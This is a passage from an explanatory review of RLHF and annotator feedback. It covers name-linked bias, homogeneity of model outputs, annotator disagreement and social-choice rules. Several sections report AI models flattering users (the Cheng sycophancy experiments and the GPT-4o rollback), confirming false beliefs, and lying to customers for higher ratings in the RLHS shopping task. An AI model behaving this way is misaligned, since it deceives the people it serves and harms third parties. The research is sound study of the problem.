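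The evidence is limited because OpenAI was testing its own models. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that the final versions may have benefited from other measures introduced after the first stage. The grader was also an OpenAI model, although for gender its ratings correlated strongly (0.86) with the average ratings of a varied group of people. Still, a consistent reduction of this size is hard to dismiss.

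Several things could explain why Sparrow got worse and OpenAI's models got better:

- **The measure.** Sparrow's tests asked about people in a text and offered a stereotypical answer. OpenAI's test looked for differences between responses to two users, mostly on everyday requests. A model can treat Melissa and Anthony identically and still tell both of them that the grandfather struggled with the app.
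- **The starting point.** The prompted baseline for Sparrow said "I don't know" to most ambiguous questions, so it had little bias to lose. OpenAI started from models with more name-linked bias and chose tasks where it was present.
- **The training data.** DeepMind had relatively few judgements about stereotypes. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its training addressed bias, so its data may have been more suitable.
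- **Visibility.** Some of the name-linked differences came with obvious mistakes, which annotators could penalise without thinking about gender at all.

OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks only "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's response described a ratio of adults to infants when the user was named Melissa, and chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was named Anthony. With the final model, both got the answer that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. An annotator who saw only the earlier response to Melissa would not know that Anthony had received something more technical, but she would know that it was a bad answer, and rewarding the correct answer removes the stereotype along with the error.

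This works less well for requests with no correct answer, such as requests for stories. The final models produced harmful stereotypes most often when writing stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% on that task, while the others stayed below 1% on every task.

A loss of variety could also have lowered the net rate of name-linked stereotypes. Suppose a model suggests nursing to 40% of women and 20% of men who ask for career advice, and engineering to everyone else. A random pair of responses, one to a woman and one to a man, fits the stereotype 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8) and reverses it 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), so the net rate is 20%. If training makes the model always give each group the answer that group used to get most often, it suggests engineering to everyone and the net rate falls to zero. But if the model had started by suggesting nursing to 60% of women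 and 40% of men, the same change would make it suggest nursing to all the women and engineering to all the men, and the net rate would rise from 20% to 100%. A lower net rate therefore doesn't show whether responses became fairer, more uniform, or both.

### Better one at a time, more alike together

Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories with or without ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories more highly, but those stories were more similar to each other. This shows that ratings of single texts can improve while the collection becomes less varied, although the experiment tested the use of a finished model rather than its training.

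Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined how similar models' responses to real requests were. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot conversations, such as for a motto or a product description, and selected 100 for their main test. They sampled 50 responses to each of these requests from each of more than 70 models, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. An embedding model then turned each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The similarity of two lists is close to 1 if the texts are nearly the same.

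When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases to advertise iPhone cases.

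A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Responses to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. Any two texts about iPhone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by measuring the similarity between responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model were above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but a good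 part of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. An LLM grader found a river in 90% of 2,150 responses from models in the original study, and in 81% of 750 responses from 15 newer models. Responses about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. If most people would also write about rivers, the models are reproducing a human habit rather than reducing variety, but *Artificial Hivemind* had no human responses for comparison.

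*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added human responses. It took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection in which at least three volunteers had answered each prompt, and sampled 50 responses to every prompt from each of 23 models. It used the same embedding model as the other two studies, so the results can be roughly compared, although the prompts differ.

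| Pairs of responses | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas from models | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is about 0.09. The models' responses were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque, where people's were more alike. The gap between one model and several people is larger, at 0.20, partly because it compares a single author with a group. Davey and colleagues defend that comparison, arguing that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same chatbot.

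The models' responses were about four times as long as the volunteers', and length can affect similarity. The researchers therefore cut every response to 500 characters and counted shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings. Responses from one model were still more alike than responses from different people in all 13 languages. This makes the finding fairly robust, though it comes from a workshop paper with only about three human answers per prompt.

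The smallest models often produced incoherent text in languages other than English, which made their responses seem varied. Across the models, those that translated better into a language tended to lose more variety in it. A developer who measured only variety might therefore prefer a model that writes incoherently.

### Did the training cause it?

These studies show that finished models are less varied than people, but they don't isolate the effect of annotators' judgements. Models may be alike because they learned from the same web pages, or from text that other models wrote. Davey and colleagues speculate that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models are more varied because their developers aligned them less heavily. Reward training can magnify small differences in reward, which is a mathematical reason to expect some narrowing.

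In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues compared 31,250 human judgements, from 25 annotators per example, with the scores of reward models and LLM graders. The scores matched human ratings less well when responses were of similar overall quality but annotators disagreed about which they liked. In such cases, there may be no better response. If the reward model still scores one slightly higher, training can make that response the language model's usual answer, even though the difference in score is arbitrary.

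Whatever the cause, the models can still write differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by asking the model to avoid what most language models would write. All five rewordings made the embeddings of the responses more varied. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the grader could classify. The gain in distinct ideas was less clear, because the effective number rose from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance, and the grader could not classify many of the new responses.

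### When annotators have nothing to disagree about

A lack of variety also affects the next round of training, because annotators usually choose between responses that models wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, an annotator who wants a religious one can't express that preference, and her choice records only which secular response she disliked least.

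To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four responses to each. The researchers selected three of the four to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. The main scales came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from emphasising economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasising personal autonomy ("self-expression").

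People in every country differed widely, but almost all the English responses from the 21 models the researchers tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time.

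Drawing more responses is an inefficient remedy. If each response independently had the same chance of being traditional, a 15% chance of finding one among four would imply a rate of about 4%. A developer would then need about 23 responses for a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is more than annotators would want to read for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four responses by asking a model to write them together and make them represent diverse values. For survival values, the share rose to 53%. The instruction did not mention either scale.

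They then tested whether models could learn the four kinds of values from the resulting data. Their main comparison used PRISM, an existing data set with responses from 21 models and a deliberately varied group of annotators. Four common methods, including direct preference optimisation and GRPO, struggled to move a model towards these values using PRISM's original responses. All four did much better with sets of responses written to differ from each other, even though a single model had written them. The choice of responses mattered more for learning these preferences than the number of models that wrote them.

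Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the five countries. It includes judgements from at least ten people on each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see where annotators disagree as well as what each one prefers.

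## Do people approve of answers that harm others, or themselves later?

People often approve of answers that harm others, or themselves later, especially when the rater is also the person who asked for help. Offering annotators a wider choice of responses, as Community Alignment does, lets them express what they want more accurately, but what they want may still hurt someone. The harm may fall on a person who has no part in the rating, such as the sister a user is complaining about, or on the user herself after she has given her rating.

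Collecting more ratings solves neither problem. Suppose a flattering response raises each user's satisfaction by one unit but reduces their sister's by three. A million ratings would give a very precise estimate of +1, although the total effect is −2. Training can then magnify the error, just as it can magnify any mild preference.

### Flattery after a quarrel

The best experimental evidence is on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and used an LLM to label whether each response explicitly approved of what the user had done. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

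One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts in which readers had voted against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers selected the posts this way. In a reply to a critic, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and a friend. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

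They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit disputes and read a response that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Its hidden instructions, quoted in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group and as the opposite for the other.

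| Difference between the flattering and the critical chatbot in the live experiment | Change |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (scale of 1 to 7) | +1.04 points, or 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising (1 to 7) | −0.49 points, or 10% |
| Rating of the responses' quality | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | +13% |

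The imagined disputes produced larger effects. Willingness to repair fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Across all three experiments, people rated the flattering responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Telling people that a response came from an AI lowered their opinion of the response but did not make it less influential.

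So a developer who trained a model on these quality ratings would reward responses that made people less willing to apologise. But it is less clear how much harm that does. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong. The live experiment deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. There was also no neutral chatbot, so the difference of 0.49 points could come partly from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. A neutral condition would be hard to design, because the researchers found that people often took neutral responses as approval. The researchers also measured only people's intentions, shortly after the conversation, so we don't know whether anyone later apologised or how the other person felt about it.

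### Whose rating is it?

Participants often didn't notice the flattery. They described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, suggests this is because the models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic language. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship beyond money.

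Readers with no stake in a dispute can judge against the person describing it, even from a one-sided account. Thousands of Reddit users did so after reading accounts written by people who wanted support. The LLM grader's labels for explicit approval and disapproval also agreed well with those of human annotators. Developers can therefore count flattering responses in the same way as responses that contain slurs, as long as someone asks annotators whether a response endorses what the user did. Subtler approval is harder to count, because the labels were not reliable when a response answered the question without commenting on the user's behaviour.

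This affects how far the experiments apply to RLHF. The participants were rating advice about themselves, or about someone they had been told to imagine being. They were more like chatbot users clicking a thumbs-up button than paid annotators comparing two responses to a stranger's question. A paid annotator has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but may still choose it if instructed to pick the response the user would like best.

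Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide evidence on both kinds of rating. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three kinds:

- **Reality distortion**: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example when the model confirms that the user's family is spying on him.
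- **Value judgement distortion**: the user leaves moral judgements to the model, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion**: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending the model's break-up message word for word.

The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using Clio, a tool for analysing conversations without exposing private details. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

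The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own. Some had sent a message the model wrote for them and then returned to complain that "it wasn't me". This suggests that people give lower ratings once they have seen the consequences. However, the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were selected. When users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, ratings were still above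 average, and most of these users still held the belief. Waiting does not make a rating more accurate if the person never finds out that anything went wrong.

These data are observational, so they can't establish that users approved because of the distortion. Each thumbs-up applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful response. People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis may be grateful for almost any reply. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. The classifier also assessed one conversation at a time, so it missed anyone who regretted following the advice but didn't come back to say so.

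Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses and sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used best-of-N selection, which keeps whichever of N responses the reward model scores highest. The share of disempowering responses among those selected would rise with N if the reward model favoured them and fall if it penalised them. The share did not change substantially as N increased.

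The reward model was therefore less biased towards disempowerment than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it offered no real protection against disempowerment. The prompts were artificial, and the grader sometimes classified near-identical responses differently, which would make a real difference harder to detect. Anthropic's training data for the reward model probably included much more than users' clicks, which may explain why the two results differ.

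### When OpenAI added users' ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update gave such clicks more influence, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

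The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

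This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no experiment that separates their effects. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. The main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't specify what that signal consisted of, but the episode doesn't show that every kind of feedback on single responses rewards flattery.

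Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought, after talking to it, that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have checked their impression. It released the update because the user data were positive.

The user trial was an aggregate evaluation covering many people and conversations, but its result was still wrong because it measured how much people liked the model. The testers could draw only on their own conversations, but they were judging whether the model behaved as it should. Asking the right question can therefore matter more than collecting a large number of judgements.

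### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies faced this problem earlier. They rank posts largely by predicting "engagement", such as whether a user will reply to, share or linger on a post. Defenders can argue that people engage with what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking users what they wanted to see.

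In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each user, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one and, if the tweet was political, whether its author was hostile towards the other side and how the tweet made them feel about that side.

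The algorithm's tweets were angrier than the latest tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread among the latest tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. These differences are modest. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them.

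The researchers also simulated a feed from the collected tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. So choosing tweets by users' considered ratings of each one, rather than by clicks, can improve a feed even on a political property such as hostility between parties.

Ratings worked against hostility here but favoured flattery in the experiments with chatbots. One plausible reason is that hostile tweets are unpleasant to read. Users felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after the algorithm's tweets, so the person giving the rating felt part of the harm immediately. Flattery is pleasant for the person who receives it, and much of the harm falls on someone else.

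As a side effect, the simulated feed may also have shown people more content that agreed with their existing views. A user can reasonably want each of ten tweets that support her side without ever choosing a feed that leaves out the other side. The problem is in the mix of tweets, so a rating of a single tweet can't reveal it.

The evidence for this alternative ranking is weaker than the evidence about Twitter's algorithm. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, and it could only reorder the twenty or so tweets they had collected from each user. Nobody used the reordered feed, and if Twitter had adopted it, people might have changed what they tweeted in response.

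### Asking people after they have seen the consequences

If the problem is that people rate too early, developers could ask them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without waiting months or letting bad advice hurt anyone. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what would happen after a conversation, and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating.

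An ordinary rating depends on the evaluator's foresight. She reads a response, forms beliefs about the world, and judges how well things will turn out if those beliefs are right:

foresight value = sum over possible states of the world of b(s) × U(s)

Here U(s) is how good the user's decision turns out to be if the world is in state s, and b(s) is the probability that the evaluator gives to that state after reading the response. A chatbot can raise this value by giving better advice, but also by making b more optimistic. The hindsight value replaces b(s) with p(s), the probability according to a simulator that has not seen the response:

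hindsight value = sum over possible states of the world of p(s) × U(s)

Liang and colleagues tested the method with a shopping assistant. The assistant can see the prices and features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. If the customer buys nothing, the utility is 0. If she buys a product that lacks a feature she needs, the utility is −1. If the product has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 gets a utility of 0.8.

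Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available has it. An honest assistant tells her so, she buys nothing, and the value to her is 0. A dishonest assistant claims that the cheapest one has 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true. When she rates the conversation, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so she rates the lie above the honest answer. After the television arrives, she knows that it is worth −1 and would rate the honest answer higher.

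This is roughly what happened when the researchers trained small open models, including Llama-2-7B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their actual utility fell below zero. The model trained on these ratings described two televisions as having 8K resolution when neither did. When ratings came after a simulated outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the model correctly answered that no television met the requirement. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

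Models trained with hindsight on shopping conversations alone also did better on general tests of truthfulness, while those trained on immediate ratings did worse than before. In a separate study, human participants made better choices with the hindsight-trained model and were also more satisfied with it.

In training, however, a larger language model played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator of consequences. The fall in utility therefore shows how immediate ratings from a simulated customer can mislead, and real customers might be easier or harder to fool. The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because the customer has a definite requirement, a table contains the correct answer, and the outcome arrives soon after the purchase. Liang and colleagues point out that training gives a chatbot no incentive to exploit the simulator's mistakes, because nothing it tells the customer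 can change them. But if the simulator wrongly predicted that confronting a relative usually ends well, the chatbot would still learn to recommend confrontation.

Hindsight could help with InstructGPT's abandoned question about whether an output was "potentially harmful", which required labellers to guess what would happen next. It helps less with harm to other people. In the shopping task, utility includes only what the customer gets. If a man follows a chatbot's advice, refuses to apologise to his sister, and is still pleased with that decision a year later, his delayed rating will be as favourable as his first. To correct this, the developer would have to show an evaluator what happened to the sister and ask the evaluator to include it in the rating.

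### From a damaged relationship to a society

Most of this evidence concerns harm to a user or someone close to them, but some of it can be extrapolated to a whole service. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if Claude's rate applied to a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. This figure counts risky conversations rather than actual harms, and the rate may differ between services because they attract different users.

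Cheng and colleagues' result can be turned into a population average in the same way. If one person in ten had a flattering conversation that lowered their willingness to repair a relationship by 0.49 points, the population average would fall by about 0.05. This assumes that the effect lasts and that nobody else is affected, and both assumptions are doubtful. The effect of one conversation might fade by the next morning, or repeated conversations might add up to more. A quarrel also involves at least two people, so someone who receives no apology may become less willing to offer one. An experiment that follows only the chatbot's users would not measure this effect on other people, which is called interference.

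Polarisation concerns how groups see each other, so even a lasting fall in people's willingness to apologise would not count as polarisation. Milli and colleagues come closest to measuring it, because they asked people how they felt about their political opponents. But they asked immediately after each tweet, so their result doesn't show whether a month of such tweets would leave the two sides colder towards each other.

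A hindsight method for polarisation would need a simulator that could predict how the attitudes of many people change over months, including people who never used the chatbot but argued with someone who had. Testing the simulator's predictions would require measurements of real populations, and a developer who had these measurements could use them to evaluate the chatbot directly.

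## Does it help to ask more annotators, or more varied ones?

Asking more annotators reduces random error, and asking more varied ones brings in viewpoints that a small pool lacks. Neither lets anyone see the model's other outputs or what happens later.

### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that don't

Adding annotators helps if they make different mistakes, but it makes the majority less accurate if most of them make the same one. Suppose annotators have to decide whether a response is harmful, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of a panel of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. But if the harm is easy to miss and each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time.

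Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that annotators' answers always express preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Annotators may also form a preference on the spot, or understand the instructions differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

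In two data sets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also flip some close votes, and a flipped verdict isn't necessarily a better one. But the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, and asking more annotators doesn't reduce that kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators are often reliable when one response is clearly better, but worry most about contested judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, which are also the closest to societal effects.

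### Who disagrees about fairness?

Some disagreement reflects real differences between people. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, showed 1,000 annotators pairs of social media comments, many of them toxic, that were nearly identical except for the group they mentioned. The annotators said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. Seeing both comments let them judge unequal treatment directly.

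Annotators whose education ended with high school were less likely than graduates to accept different treatment, with odds 0.79 times as high. If 30% of graduates accepted it, about 25% of the high-school group would. Political independents were also less likely to accept it than Democrats, but there was no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans, or between men and women. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people probably differ less about ordinary comments.

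Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*). About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, counting even "agree" and "strongly agree" as different. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

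But filling demographic quotas doesn't guarantee that a panel includes the relevant viewpoints. In the same study, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lerner and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one group's judgements usually predicted that group no better than classifiers trained on other groups did. Combining the groups' classifiers with equal weight still worked better than training a single classifier on all the annotations, perhaps because groups with many annotators no longer dominated.

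How developers handle disagreement between annotators also affects the trained model. Ali and colleagues trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings. According to an LLM grader, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's verdict. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, because keeping every rating left about three labels per response instead of one.

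### Combining the judgements

When annotators disagree, someone has to choose a rule for combining their judgements. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, shows how much the result can depend on that rule. *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options, which could be three responses to one prompt.

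| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). These preferences form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest result, A over B, and B wins. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.

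Standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof, which assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score. Under these conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by the chance that a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. In the example, it would rank C first, although C is the favourite of the fewest people. The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which seems useful against polarisation, but critics object that it favours bland options for the same reason.

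Some developers instead reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. The ranking then depends on how many comparisons a response wins, and A, B and C tie with one win each.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the model produces a fourth response that rewords B, and annotators choose between the two versions of B at random. Each version now gets 35.5 points and C gets 35, so B overtakes C even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce near-copies, so the result can depend on how many versions of an answer are in the sample.

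No rule avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets a short list of reasonable conditions for ranking them. Two of these conditions are that an option everyone prefers to another must rank above it, and that the ranking of two options must not depend on what people think of a third. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule for combining rankings has to relax the second condition, and that developers should choose the rule deliberately.

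### Does RLHF serve people well on average?

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 70 users each gain one unit from getting response X instead of Y, while 30 users each lose three. The average user loses 0.2 units. But if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, X wins about 53% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argued that such losses can be very large. They measured distortion, which compares the average benefit users get from the trained model with the best achievable average. In their analysis, distortion could grow exponentially with a parameter that sets how closely people's choices follow their preferences.

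*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch in the data. Annotators may compare responses that the model being trained would rarely write. If the data match the model's own responses, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. Otherwise, the loss depends on the logarithm of the mismatch. A response that is 20 times as common in the data as in the model's output gives a logarithm of about 3, and one that is 400 times as common gives about 6. The paper therefore describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

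Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend RLHF on different grounds. RLHF can violate most of the standard conditions in social choice theory, but it respects majority preferences under assumptions they consider realistic.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more critical. They argue that pooling everyone's comparisons can give minorities too little weight, and propose maximising average welfare subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. Suppose one response benefits 90 people by one unit each and harms ten people by four units each, while another affects nobody. Average welfare is highest, at 0.5, if the model always gives the first response. If no group may lose more than one unit per person, the model can give that response at most a quarter of the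 time, and the average falls to 0.125. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead propose giving groups influence in proportion to their share of the population.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also point to externalities, the side effects of one person's actions on others. Everyone who gives feedback changes a model that other people use, so someone who misreports their preferences to get their way can leave others worse off. Who takes part also matters, because if one community supplies most of the feedback, everyone else gets a model fitted mainly to that community.

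The defence and the criticism of RLHF are compatible, because a model can be nearly as useful as possible on average while serving a small group badly. An average over users also leaves out any harm to people who never use the model.

### Witnesses, customers or representatives

Coyne argues that the role of annotators should also determine how developers choose them, check their work and combine their answers.

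Annotators can serve as witnesses only to facts they have observed. For those facts, developers can check whether annotators agree and may reasonably use the majority's answer. An annotator can see that a response contains a slur, but she can only predict whether it will make readers more hostile. Even if 500 annotators make the same prediction, they may share a mistaken theory about how readers react.

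Annotators are also unreliable judges of public opinion. Lerner and colleagues asked people to guess how the average American would judge each pair of comments. LGBTQ+ annotators' guesses matched their own opinions 73% of the time, and the guesses of annotators over 67 did so 90% of the time. Since the researchers had chosen pairs that divide people, many of these guesses must have been wrong. A developer who wants to know what the public finds unfair would do better to ask a representative sample for their own opinions and record the percentage who hold each one.

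When annotators express their own preferences, as customers do, a majority vote throws away information, because their disagreements reflect differences in what they want rather than errors. These preferences are useful for deciding what to offer each person, but they are a poor guide to harm that falls on other people, or on the annotators themselves later.

Representatives, by contrast, can settle questions that have no factual answer, such as whether a model should make 41% of its fictional lawyers women, matching the profession in the United States, or 50%. A representative panel could reasonably decide this, provided its members see the totals and know what they are choosing between. If they only compare individual stories about lawyers, nobody has asked them about the overall proportion, which is the question they are best placed to answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on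 methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, and appointing people to speak for those who can't easily give feedback, such as small children.

### How Community Notes finds agreement across a divide

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), shows that single ratings can reveal a social pattern. Volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Originally, a note needed 84% of raters to find it helpful, so a large group with one political outlook could push its notes through. In February 2022, Twitter switched to bridging, which favours notes that people on opposing sides approve of.

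Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, using the system's original name. The algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The viewpoints are positions on a line, with zero in the middle. The product of the rater's and note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for these effects. In the basic version, X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is within 0.5 of zero.

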